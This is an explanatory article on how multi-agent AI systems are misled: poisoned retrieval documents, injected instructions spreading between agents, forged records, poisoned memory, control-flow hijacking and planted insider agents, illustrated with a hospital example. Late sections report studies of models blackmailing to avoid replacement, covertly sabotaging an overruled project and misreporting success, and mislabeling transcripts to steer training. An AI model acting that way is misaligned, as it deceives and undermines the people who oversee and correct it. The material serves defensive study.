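# Security risks of distributed multi-agent AI systems and the monitoring of knowledge-based systems for deceptive content

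## Distributed knowledge-based systems and the assumption of good faith

A knowledge-based system is a computer program that answers questions or gives advice by reasoning over stored knowledge. For decades the best-known kind was the expert system, which might suggest a diagnosis to a doctor. Language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text, now do much of the same work, often after looking up relevant documents. Increasingly, a knowledge-based system consists of several programs that exchange claims and share a store of knowledge. If one program sends a false claim, the others may reason from it, and the person who reads the final advice may never learn where the claim came from. The false claim may be a mistake, but someone may also have planted it deliberately, and research on monitoring these systems for deception starts from that possibility.

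### From expert systems to language-model agents

The builders of an expert system ask specialists what they know and record the answers in a form a computer can calculate with. The simplest form is the if-then rule. The Dartmouth's *Thayer researchers develop method of detecting lies* (2019) quotes an example from the engineer Deqing Li: if the weather is good, I walk my dog. Such firm rules seldom work in medicine, where a symptom makes a disease more likely without proving it. Many expert systems therefore use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for a proposition and probabilities express how one proposition bears on another. *Argument Formation in the Reasoning Process* (Li and Santos, 2012) gives an example of a link in which the second proposition has a 0.9 probability of being true if the first is true.

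Two nodes are enough to show how it works. Let K be "the patient's kidneys are impaired" and H "the level of the drug in the patient's blood is too high". An arrow runs from K to H, because impaired kidneys clear the drug slowly. Specialists supply three numbers, here invented ones. One patient in five has impaired kidneys, so P(K) = 0.2. The level is too high in 90% of those patients, so P(H | K) = 0.9, and in 10% of everyone else, so P(H | not K) = 0.1. When a blood test shows a high level, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the kidneys are at fault:

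P(K | H) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 0.69

If the specialist who supplied the 0.9 enters 0.1 instead, the same rule gives 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. This is the figure from before the test, so the system treats an alarming blood result as no evidence about the kidneys. The arithmetic is correct in both cases and does not depend on whether the specialist was honest or careful.

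A language model has no such table of probabilities to inspect. To make it answer from particular sources, engineers add retrieval, in which a search component finds passages that match the question and copies them into the model's input. The model then writes its answer from those passages. The system's knowledge store consists of the documents, databases and shared notes that it reads and writes.

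Many of these models now run as agents, which are programs that receive information, decide, and then act or report. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) adds that an agent works without direct human intervention and takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, joint decisions or delegated tasks.

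*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) extends retrieval from what people have written to what other agents have written. Some agents deposit step-by-step records of how they carried out a task, and other agents look these up when they face a task of their own. On simulated household chores and tasks in a web browser, agents with access to the records did better and needed fewer steps. These gains came from relying on records written by agents they had never trained or coordinated with.

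### Why designers divide the work

According to *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985), the original reasons for using several agents were that a group might finish a task sooner than a single agent, or complete a task that a single agent could not. Designers of language-model systems also divide the work by role. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) lists planner, retriever, executor, reviewer and coordinator among the usual roles. Often no single organisation could build the whole system, because several organisations own the knowledge and the software. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) describes such open systems, in which agents represent stakeholders with their own aims and may join or leave at any time.

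A hospital might run a medicines-advice system of seven agents. A doctor asks whether a patient with a chest infection can take a certain antibiotic, and at what dose. A retriever searches the guideline library and passes on the relevant pages. Four specialist advisers, one each for kidneys, heart, infections and drug interactions, read the pages and the patient's record and send their opinions to a coordinator, which combines them into a recommendation. Once the doctor accepts it, an ordering agent sends the prescription to the pharmacy. All seven agents read from and write to a shared memory of earlier cases. The hospital built most of the agents, but outside companies supply two of the advisers and update them whenever they choose. The library takes in documents from publishers, drug makers and hospital staff.

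If the system were one program with one owner, a single team could at least in principle check every rule, but nobody can do that here. Oey, Warnier and Brazier, in *Security in Large-Scale Open Distributed Multi-Agent Systems*, explain that the designers of a closed environment know all the parties in advance and usually trust them, so security often stays implicit, whereas an open environment needs explicit measures. The hospital falls between the two because it knows who its suppliers are but cannot inspect the inner workings of their products.

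Authentication gives only limited protection against false claims. Suppose the interactions adviser reports that it checked the patient's current medicines and found no conflict. A digital signature proves that the message came from that adviser, but not that the check took place. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) argues that the receiver has only the sender's word for that. Once one agent accepts a false claim, every agent further along may use it as a premise.

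Errors accumulate even when every agent acts in good faith. In *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, Mittal (2026) considers a chain of three agents, each right 85% of the time. The final answer is right only about 61% of the time (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), and no step shows any sign of trouble. This calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Mittal also argues that agents which share training data tend to fail on the same inputs. That would reduce the loss along a chain, but it also makes a second opinion much less useful, since the hospital's four advisers may all agree and all be wrong.

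Memory spreads claims even further. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) compares three designs: private memories, whose contents reach other agents only through messages; a shared pool that every agent reads and writes; and a hybrid in which agents keep their own histories but share general procedures. The hospital uses a shared pool. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identifies four ways in which shared memory fails: entries leak to agents without permission to see them, outdated entries keep circulating, contradictory entries persist, and provenance (the record of where a claim came from and which agents handled or changed it) is lost. If the kidney adviser's guess about a safe dose loses its provenance, an agent that finds it a month later cannot tell it from a line in a guideline.

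### The good-faith assumption

The hospital need not worry much about any of this if every agent pursues the hospital's goal and reports honestly. Designers have mostly assumed this. Rosenschein and Genesereth observed in 1985 that virtually all researchers in their field assumed that agents had identical or at least compatible goals and would exchange data and do whatever tasks the others requested. They named this the benevolent agent assumption and rejected it. In one of their examples, autonomous vehicles from two allied armies meet but have different goals. Their framework let such agents make deals, but it made every promise binding, so an agent could not promise one thing and do another.

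Wooldridge and Jennings distinguish benevolence, the assumption that agents have no conflicting goals, from veracity, the assumption that no agent knowingly communicates false information. Either can hold without the other. An adviser from a rival company might refuse to share its data but never lie, while an adviser designed purely for the patient's benefit might exaggerate a risk to make sure the coordinator gives it weight. Under the good-faith assumption, every agent and every human expert behind the system both shares the system's goal and reports honestly.

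*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) formalises the receiver's half of the assumption as a "trust rule", under which an agent believes whatever another agent tells it. An ordering agent that acts on any recommendation it receives is following this rule, even though the rule looks naive when written out.

Santos and Johnson (2004) argued in *Toward detecting deception in intelligent systems* that the more a decision maker depends on electronic sources, the more a sound decision depends on detecting deceptive information from them. The same year, they observed that most knowledge-based systems until then had assumed that all the experts involved were working in good faith toward a shared goal. They asked what follows if an agent may deliberately mislead other agents, or the human who decides, to achieve a goal of its own.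 As the kidney network shows, one consequence is that a system can reason without error and still deliver the advice a dishonest contributor wanted, so something has to examine the contributions as well as the reasoning. A monitor is a component or person that examines messages, claims or agents for signs of deception and raises alarms.

Santos and Li (2010), in *On Deception Detection in Multiagent Systems*, went further and called the benevolence assumption rarely valid in the real world. That seems too strong as a general claim. A hospital that builds all seven agents and writes its own guidelines has decent grounds for assuming good faith, at least among its own staff. Those grounds weaken with each outside supplier or document it relies on.

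Agents increasingly interact on an assumption of good faith. Mittal examines the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, two standards through which agents call tools and one another. Under both, an agent or tool publishes a description of what it can do. The description has no field for how often the results are correct or for the evidence behind the claim, so a reliable adviser and a poor one can publish the same text. According to Mittal, the protocols still treat advertised capability as fact.

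### Judging an agent by its record

Agents have usually decided whether to trust a partner by using ratings of its past behavior. Ramchurn and colleagues define trust as an agent's belief that another party will keep its word even when it could gain by breaking it. The agent can form that belief by rating the outcome of each of its own dealings with the party and updating a running total, or by collecting ratings from others, which together form the party's reputation. On eBay, for example, buyers' ratings of +1 and −1 add up to a seller's score.

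Keeping score requires no knowledge of the subject, which is a great practical advantage. The coordinator could rate the kidney adviser without knowing anything about kidneys, provided that somebody eventually finds out which advice was right. There is also some evidence that honest agents do better when agents interact often. In simulations by Sen and Dutta, which Ramchurn and colleagues survey, agents that reciprocated cooperation outperformed liars in most settings. Liars who colluded did well when interactions were few and many of the other agents cooperated unconditionally. That exception is worrying because a newly installed adviser among six agents that cooperate by design is in a similar position.

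A deceiver can also get around a record of past behaviour. Ramchurn and colleagues describe sellers who take the money for poor goods, leave, and return under a new identity, as well as strategic liars who know how others rate them and adapt their behaviour accordingly. Witnesses may lie about third parties. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that buy and sell, adds that one adversary can create many identities to manipulate a reputation system. A long good record also hides a single well-chosen lie. If an adviser gives 100 honest reports and then lies once, about the one drug its owner sells, its score drops from 100% to 99%. Mittal points out that a supplier can replace the model behind an unchanged description, so the score may not even describe the program in use.

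Santos and Johnson instead borrowed models of deception from psychology and cognitive science, and looked for reports that departed from an agent's usual pattern of agreement with other agents. This method also requires a history, but it is a history of opinions, so nobody needs to have graded the agent's conduct. An adviser with a spotless record can therefore still come under suspicion for one report.

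### Deception, error and misleading truth

Philosophers do not agree even on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, the most widely accepted one is a statement that the speaker does not believe, made with the intention that someone else believe it. Deception is broader, and the philosopher quoted in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* includes true statements that mislead and the deliberate withholding of information. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), an experiment in which language-model agents played a game of hidden roles, likewise counts falsifying a claim, hiding information and speaking in a way that invites a false belief.

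The hospital can suffer all of these. Suppose the heart adviser comes from a company that sells an antibiotic. The adviser might falsely report that a competing drug disturbs the heart rhythm, or it might cite the one trial that found this effect and leave out five later trials that did not. Every sentence in the second report is true, so a checker that compares each sentence with the literature will pass it. Deceptive content is therefore anything, including a true statement, that someone puts into the system to produce a false belief.

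An error is false content produced without intent to mislead. A kidney adviser makes an error if it confuses milligrams with micrograms, or if it produces a fluent, well-formed summary that is wrong but shows no sign of doubt, a fault Mittal calls "confident-wrong". Either error could harm the patient as badly as a lie. However, an agent that made an error has no reason to resist correction, while a deceptive agent may change its method and try again.

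Attributing intent to software is awkward, but Sarkadi and colleagues do so when they define deception as an agent's intention to make another agent believe something the first believes to be false, in pursuit of a further goal. Wooldridge and Jennings defend such language as a practical way to explain and predict the behaviour of systems too complex to describe mechanically. In many cases, though, the intention belongs to a person. If a drug maker's employee slips a doctored guideline into the library, the retriever and the advisers may pass on its deceptive content without intending to deceive anyone.

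It helps to ask whether deceptive content came from an insider or an outside compromise. An insider is a legitimate member of the system that works against the system's goal, whether someone planted it, someone took it over, or it acts on its own. In an outside compromise, a non-member works through the documents, messages, tools or services that the system reads. One example is prompt injection, which hides an instruction in text that a language model should treat only as data.

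The older literature uses some terms inconsistently, and the same word can have opposite meanings in papers from a single research group. "Disinformation" commonly means falsehood spread on purpose, and "misinformation" means falsehood spread unintentionally. In 2004, Santos and Johnson reversed these meanings when they wrote of "unintentional disinformation" and "intentional misinformation". By 2012, Li and Santos were following the common usage, contrasting deception with "unintentional misinformation".

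## How attackers outside the system get false content into it

An outsider may be able to mislead the hospital's doctors without breaking into anything, by putting a document, a message or a web page where one of the seven agents will read it. The agents can then pass the contents on to a doctor. Whether this works depends on where the attacker starts and on what each agent does with the content before passing it on.

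### A map of the ways in

*SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems and distinguishes four positions an attacker can start from. An external attacker controls content or services outside the system, like a drug maker's employee who submits documents to the guideline library. A user-level attacker works through the ordinary user interface, like someone with a clinician's login at the hospital. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, perhaps through the company that supplies the heart adviser. An infrastructure attacker controls something all the agents depend on, such as the database behind the shared memory or the software that routes messages. External and user-level attackers count as outsiders because they control none of the agents.

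The review also identifies six points where one part of a system influences another. Here is how a doctored guideline might pass each of them in the hospital.

| Crossing point | What crosses there | What the doctored guideline could do |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Documents enter the library | It enters alongside genuine guidelines |
| Messages | Advisers send opinions to the coordinator | An adviser repeats its dose and leaves out who published it |
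| Stored state | Agents write past cases to shared memory | Its dose becomes part of a "previous case" |
| Delegated authority | The ordering agent acts on a recommendation | A prescription goes out with no other basis |
| Joint decisions | The coordinator combines four opinions | All four advisers agree because all four read it |
| Oversight | A monitor or a pharmacist can stop an order | It escapes a check that covers only the final wording |

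Attackers who start from the same position can differ in what they are able to do. For example, two employees may both be allowed to submit documents, but one might reach only a general reading list while the other reaches the dosing tables. Research has also covered some kinds of attack more than others. Ling, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure LLM Agents*, surveyed 247 papers and found that most concern prompt injection and the hijacking of an agent's tools, while corrupted memory and spread between agents are only now becoming central concerns.

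### Poisoned documents in the knowledge store

Suppose the employee's guideline gives too high a dose of an antibiotic for patients with kidney disease. Nothing happens until a doctor asks a question for which the retriever selects it. Retrievers commonly select by similarity of meaning. A program called an embedding model converts the question q and each document d into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The retriever scores each document by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors,

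sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

and passes on the few with the highest scores. The doctored guideline therefore has two hurdles to clear. It must outrank enough genuine documents, and it must then persuade a model that may have a genuine guideline in front of it as well. The best-known early attack, PoisonedRAG (2024), used passages built to do both, according to *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026).

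An attacker must first get the malicious text retrieved, which is easy only if the text is tuned to match an expected question. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* that earlier experiments often skipped this step, for example by having the user ask about the latest email when the latest email was the malicious one. When they put natural questions to 11 standard document collections, malicious text that hadn't been tuned for retrieval was never retrieved. Once they tuned the text to match an expected question, it was retrieved almost every time, with eight different embedding models. The tuning cost as little as $0.21 per question.

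That attacker still had to guess what the user would ask. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found a way to avoid guessing. Deep-research agents are teams of agents that split a question into many web searches and write a report with citations. On many topics, they keep arriving at the same few pages, some of which anyone can write on.

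The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and restaurants, to three openly available systems. Sites with user-written content, chiefly Reddit, supplied between 17% and 23% of the pages the systems retrieved. For each system and topic the researchers picked the user-written page that came up most often and appended about 13 words recommending something that does not exist. They made the change inside a test set-up that intercepts search results on their way to the agents, so the live web stayed as it was. The chance that a report recommends the invention is then a product:

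P(mention) = P(exposure) × P(mention | exposure),

where exposure means that a search returned the altered page. For the system called Co-STORM this came to 0.606 × 0.506, or about 31% of reports. For the other two, STORM and OmniThink, it was 37% and 22%. Part of the difference lies in the design. Co-STORM took every retrieved snippet into its knowledge base, whereas OmniThink kept only the passages closest in meaning to the part of the report it was writing.

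In a second test, closer to the hospital case, Zhang and colleagues adapted 460 questions from online communities about supplements and other substances that regulators have largely not approved, and tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist. The altered text reached the agents in 99 runs, and 46 reports, one in ten overall, mentioned the compound. Moderators of supplement forums had already acknowledged real attempts at this kind of manipulation.

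GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote the reports in these experiments, and a current model might be harder to fool. But a better model would not reduce exposure much, because exposure depends mainly on what the searches return. It also varied widely by topic. On weight-loss supplements, attackers had almost no pages to target, because the agents rarely returned to the same user-written page. The researchers suspect that sources such as health authorities' websites dominate those results. A hospital library that takes documents from a short list of publishers should be similarly protected, though less so with each contributor it adds.

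### Instructions and falsehoods that agents relay

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a multi-agent system, an injected instruction can also spread from one agent to another. When the retriever copies the instruction from a web page into a report, the infection adviser receives it from another agent in the system rather than from an outside page. If the injected text also includes an instruction to repeat it, the adviser may include it in its own report to the coordinator.

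*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) reports that *Prompt Infection* (2024) demonstrated this kind of spread through direct messages between agents. The newer paper examines spread without direct messages or shared memory. An agent picks up the text during an ordinary reading task that a person has authorised, and deposits it again during an ordinary writing task.

If each affected agent passes such text to c others, and each of those is affected with probability p, then one affected agent produces c × p new ones on average. As in an epidemic, the text can take over the system only if c × p exceeds 1, and otherwise it dies out. An adviser that reports only to the coordinator therefore cannot start this kind of spread, because c is 1, but one that writes to a memory read by six other agents can if p is above about 0.17. The value of p may also fall as agents paraphrase the text, so *Mind Viruses*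 (2026) estimates it separately for each step along a chain of agents.

Measured success rates vary widely. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31.2% success rate, before any defences, across 14 injection routes into a six-agent system built to resemble production software. Chang and colleagues placed a single poisoned email in a multi-agent workflow running on GPT-4o. When a user asked for a summary of emails on a common topic, the agents sent the user's secret login keys to the attacker in over 80% of trials. In *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), by contrast, injections into a group chat mostly failed, and when one agent did give away a secret, the other two did not repeat it, though the samples were very small. In a second set-up, where a root agent coordinated sub-agents, a prompt that failed in all five runs succeeded in three of five when the experimenters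 repeated it up to 15 times.

Newer models seem to resist overt instructions better, but they can still pass on false content. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding assistants in which a strong model can send cheaper models, called sub-agents, to read files. An instruction addressed to automated readers failed everywhere they tried it, but a forged record containing no instructions often succeeded.

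They wrote 180 fictional facts, each with a question that has two possible answers. For each fact they stored the genuine record among other files, together with a forgery that supported the wrong answer. Most forgeries carried two clues for a careful reader: a date earlier than that of the record it claimed to correct, and a missing catalogue line that every genuine record had. The strong model then answered either after searching the files itself or after delegating the search. These are the numbers of wrong answers out of 180:

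| Product and type of forgery | Strong model reads | Weaker model reads and answers | Strong model relies on weaker one | Strong model relies on an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, a senior archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, a correction without the two clues | 175 | not run | 173 | not run |
| Codex, a senior archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
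| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | not run | 122 | not run |

Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no harm, so the damage comes mainly from the weaker reader, not from delegation itself. Some of what the weaker model left out was visible in Claude Code. With the five forged documents, a strong model that opened the forgery itself remarked on its missing provenance in all 180 runs, while the weaker model's report mentioned the problem in only 96. The strong model still gave the wrong answer in 21 of the 96 runs where the report mentioned it (22%), compared with 54 of the 84 where the report left it out (64%). This is only a correlation, and with the archivist's note the same omission made no clear difference.

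Whether a model adopts a false claim also depends on how the claim reaches it. In a simulation, models adopted a false report in 102 of 120 trials (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result, but in 18 of 39 (46%) when the same text arrived as a message from a peer. A hospital coordinator that treats its advisers' opinions as tool results would presumably adopt false reports at closer to the higher rate.

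In another simulation, Wang and Mannby built a chain in which an attacker misled a worker, the worker reported to an aggregator, and the aggregator gave the final answer. Given only the worker's report, five aggregators, including some of the strongest models tested, repeated a misled worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When the researchers also gave the aggregator the source, it made no errors.

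Two features of the main experiment limit how far its results apply to everyday use. The researchers forced the strong model to delegate, whereas in practice it might have opened the file itself. They also designed the forgeries so that only careful readers would catch them, which is when a weak reader does the most harm. The strong model can also fail on its own, as in the last row of the table, where it gave the wrong answer more than half the time.

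### False entries that outlive their source

A poisoned message takes effect when an agent reads it, but a poisoned memory entry can take effect later and may remain after the hospital has removed the original document from the library. The attacker doesn't need to do anything further. An agent reads the false content during a task, the memory system saves a summary of the task, and a search during a later task retrieves the summary as part of the system's own experience.

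In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed this process in five memory systems. They combined tasks from office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat into 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions, with each sequence limited to one field. In the first session, they appended a malicious instruction to the result of one tool, then let the agent, which ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, continue.

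Four of the five systems stored the instruction in some form in at least about 98% of runs. The fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts and loses some detail. The agent did not always act on a stored instruction. It did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% of runs with Mem0 and 46% with A-MEM, and the other systems fell between these. Counted by task, the range was 8% to 21%. In one banking run the researchers inspected, Graphiti had saved the instruction word for word, but its search returned only short facts about how things were related, which did not include the instruction.

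Poisoned content can remain in an agent's memory after the original entries are deleted. When an agent retrieves a poisoned entry and acts on it, the memory system may save a summary of that session, and the summary also contains the poison. In A-MEM, 60% of the later sessions that retrieved poison retrieved only original entries, 32% retrieved both originals and summaries descended from them, and 8% retrieved only the descendants. Deleting the original entries would therefore have left some poison retrievable in about 40% of those sessions.

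Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues also tuned the instruction to each memory system, which raised the share of affected runs to between 30% and 71%. When they first loaded about 50 earlier conversations, poisoned entries had to compete with many harmless ones, and the attack affected fewer later tasks in every system. It stopped working altogether in Letta but still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs in Memora. A hospital would probably be at greatest risk in the first weeks after installation, when the shared memory holds few cases.

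These experiments used a single agent that read its own notes, but the hospital's agents also read one another's. The closest evidence for that setting comes from *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026), which concerns an agent that answers questions about electronic health records and keeps one memory for all staff. The attacker is a user who, through a series of plausible exchanges, leads the agent to save a record that links one patient's identifier to another patient's data. The entry is short and hard to audit, and the agent can retrieve it when a colleague later asks a question.

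*SAFE-Mem* (2026) reports an attack in the same setting that led the agent to draft code for the wrong patient on 72.4% of the questions about the victim. When the system didn't check whose authority each memory entry carried, 44.4% of the attacks reached execution. This attacker needs a login, but that only narrows the hospital's suspects to everyone who uses the system.

The hospital could reduce the risk by saving and retrieving less, but its agents would then do worse on long tasks. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), writing to memory and retrieving from it aggressively improves agents' performance on these tasks, but also gives poisoned content more chances to be stored and retrieved.

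### Control-flow hijacking

Unlike the attacks so far, which change agents' beliefs, control-flow hijacking changes which agent acts next and on what task. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025) formally defines a multi-agent system as a directed graph, with agents as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A run is a sequence of actions in which the output of each action helps determine the next. An input hijacks the control flow if, once the system has processed it, the rest of the sequence leads to the output the attacker wanted.

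In the hospital, for example, the retriever might open a supplier's web page, as it is supposed to, and find what looks like a routine notice that some further step must come first. It reports the notice because its job is to report what pages contain. The coordinator adds the step to its plan and assigns it to the ordering agent, the only agent able to carry it out. The ordering agent takes its tasks from the coordinator, so it sends the pharmacy an order that originated with whoever wrote the web page. The doctor may never have seen the order.

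Each handoff in this sequence is legitimate, since the retriever may inform the coordinator and the coordinator may instruct the ordering agent. The fault appears only when the steps are considered together, because the hospital never meant a web page to instruct the ordering agent. The system wrongly treats permission as carrying over from one link to the next. Yang, Xu and colleagues analyse a published attack of the same form, in which outside content passed through trusted agents to one that could run code or send email. In their analysis, the violation becomes clear only to someone who traces the content's origin and the authority behind each action along the whole path.

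The last link is an old computer security problem called the confused deputy, in which a program with special powers uses them for someone who has no right to them. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), this can happen between agents only if they can delegate tasks and the receiving agent assumes that requests from upstream have been approved. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the problem. In a customer-service example from *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), a safety test of one agent shows only routine tickets, and a test of the other shows only routine refunds.

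### What distribution adds to the risk

A forged document can also mislead a single language model, so an attack on a multi-agent system does not by itself show that dividing the work among agents created the danger. Yang, Xu and colleagues sort the possible effects of interaction into four classes, mostly by what would happen without the connection between the agents.

An inherited effect stays much the same without the connection. For example, the forgery without clues fooled the strong model 175 times out of 180 when it read alone and 173 times when it delegated. An amplified effect could occur without the connection, but interaction makes it more likely, more persistent or more harmful. With the five forged documents in Claude Code, the strong model's errors rose from one to 75 when it relied on a weaker reader. Copies of a false entry in a shared memory would also count as amplification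 if they reached agents that had never encountered the original.

An effect produced by combination appears only when several agents or steps combine. For instance, researchers have split a harmful instruction into fragments and compared the effect of putting one fragment into a system with the effect of putting in all of them. The hijacked hospital order probably belongs in this class too, if no single agent can both read web pages and place orders. The fourth class covers properties that exist only between agents, such as the independence of the four advisers' opinions or the fairness of a vote. A lone agent cannot collude, so disconnecting the agents would remove the property under study, and a researcher must keep the group together and vary the relation between its members.

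Few experiments compare a group of agents with a single agent, which is necessary to tell inherited effects from amplified ones. A hospital choosing between seven agents and one would need the same comparison. The review examined 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that dealt with an inherited or an amplified effect, only six compared the group with a single agent. The other 15 showed that an attack succeeds against a group, but one agent doing the same job might have been just as easy to fool.

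The answer also depends on which single agent the hospital compares the team with. The team that made 75 errors did far worse than its strong member alone, which made one, but better than its weak member alone, which made 136. Adding a strong coordinator to a weak reader nearly halved the errors, even though the coordinator never saw the files.

### When more agents make a system safer

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured the effect of design by giving the same harmful tasks to differently organised teams. Their attacker was a malicious user asking for something the system should refuse, so the results apply to false content only by analogy. With GPT-4o and 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, a single agent completed 10% of the tasks, a planner with one executor 5%, a planner that gave out one action at a time 3%, and a planner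 with two specialists 38%.

The refusal rates may explain this. The single agent refused 75% of the tasks while planning, and the planner with one executor refused 94%, possibly because a planner without tools concentrates on judging the request. With two specialists, the refusal rate fell to 40%. The planner had begun breaking tasks into small steps, and each specialist saw only a harmless-looking piece. When four specialists talked directly to one another and could all see the whole task, they completed 7% of the harmful tasks, compared with 31% when a central planner directed the same four.

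The four agents that talked directly were safer but completed only 81% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 98% under the planner. But on tasks that asked for malicious code, every multi-agent design was less safe than a single agent. The riskiest was a chain in which one agent designs, the next writes, the next reviews and the last tests. It completed 42.5% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.4% for the single agent. The model mattered at least as much as the design. GPT-5.4 completed none of the harmful coding tasks and at most 3% of the harmful browser tasks, no matter how Hagag and colleagues divided the browser work among specialists.

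The analogy suggests letting the hospital's advisers see the doctor's full question and the original guideline pages, instead of a fragment of the question and another agent's summary. That should make a falsified page easier to catch, as long as the page contains some sign of the falsification.

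## How an insider can change what a group of agents concludes

An insider already takes part in the agents' discussions, so it does not have to get anything past the hospital's retriever. Suppose the heart adviser's supplier sells an antibiotic and has set the adviser up to favour that drug. The adviser can recommend it in every discussion, through the ordinary channels and with a valid signature on every message. Whether the hospital's advice changes depends on how much weight the other agents give the adviser and whether they have any evidence of their own.

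### Planted, taken over, or acting on its own

This heart adviser is a planted insider that has served someone else's goal since the hospital installed it. In the idw press release *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026), the computer scientist Samira Abedini describes the same danger in open networks, where one provider might configure its agent to steer the group's decision. Such an agent keeps arguing for its position until the others adopt it, without taking control of them or rewriting their instructions.

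Other insiders start out honest. An attacker might break into the supplier's servers and replace the model behind the adviser, or plant a standing instruction in the adviser's memory. The distinction between this and an outside compromise is not sharp. An adviser that repeats one forged page has only been deceived, but it becomes an insider if an outsider can steer its reports from case to case.

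A model may also act against its operator when no attacker is involved. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described a test in which Claude Opus 4 was placed in a simulated company and read emails implying that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that Anthropic then tested 16 models and stressed that the problem was not unique to its own. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s Claude Blackmail Research Shows a Bigger Agentic AI Risk*, nobody in the scenarios asked for sabotage, and Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments.

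The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards stopped blackmailing people in these tests, though Anthropic still treats the problem as open. Agents have also caused harm outside simulations. For example, OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform in July 2026. After a security incident involving Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic simulated the same situation with two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates", and only after stating that their environment was simulated.

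Newer simulations have also produced subtler behaviour than blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) had models act as research agents on a fictional project to remove certain internal features from an AI model. The project leader had overruled the agent's objections to the project. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed a file of zeros where the training program would look for its settings, so the program ran normally but removed nothing. The agent then reported a successful run and admitted the change only when the leader asked pointed questions.

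Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged the project in 11 of 20 runs. One other model did so once, and the remaining ten never did in 200 runs, although most of them sometimes intervened openly. These figures do not measure how often agents sabotage real projects, because the researchers looked for scenarios that produce failures and refined this one partly against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test.

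In another experiment, Lynch and colleagues asked Claude models to judge transcripts in which another model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the researchers told Claude Mythos Preview that transcripts with this label would help train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label in 85.6% of calls. When they attached that consequence to the opposite label, the figure fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of the labels also reduced the wrong answers, to 6.7%, but the model then mostly declined to give a label. The transcripts were chosen to involve values that Claude models tend to defend, so the rates would probably be lower on routine material. Still, a model that misreports to influence what happens next is itself an insider, and a hospital that uses a model as a monitor might be installing one.

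An insider's origin affects how it might be detected. An adviser that someone takes over may later start to differ from its own record. A planted adviser has no honest record to depart from, and a model acting on its own may behave perfectly until a task conflicts with its preferences.

### A model of how opinions shift

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published a model in 1990 of how people in a group revise their opinions. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, apply it to language-model agents. An opinion here is the probability an agent gives to some answer, such as "this drug disturbs the heart rhythm". In each round, agent i moves to

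xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢ sᵢ + (1 − gᵢ) [aᵢ xᵢ(t) + (1 − aᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)].

The first term pulls the agent back to sᵢ, the opinion it held before the discussion, with a strength gᵢ called stubbornness. The rest blends its current opinion with the group's opinions. Inertia, aᵢ, measures how slowly the agent leaves its current opinion, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives agent j. The weights each agent gives add up to 1.

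Suppose the hospital lets its four advisers debate. The heart adviser holds opinion 1 and never moves, while the three honest advisers start at 0. They have no inertia, share the same stubbornness g, and give the heart adviser weight w. Their common opinion x then follows a simpler rule:

x(t+1) = (1 − g) [w + (1 − w) x(t)].

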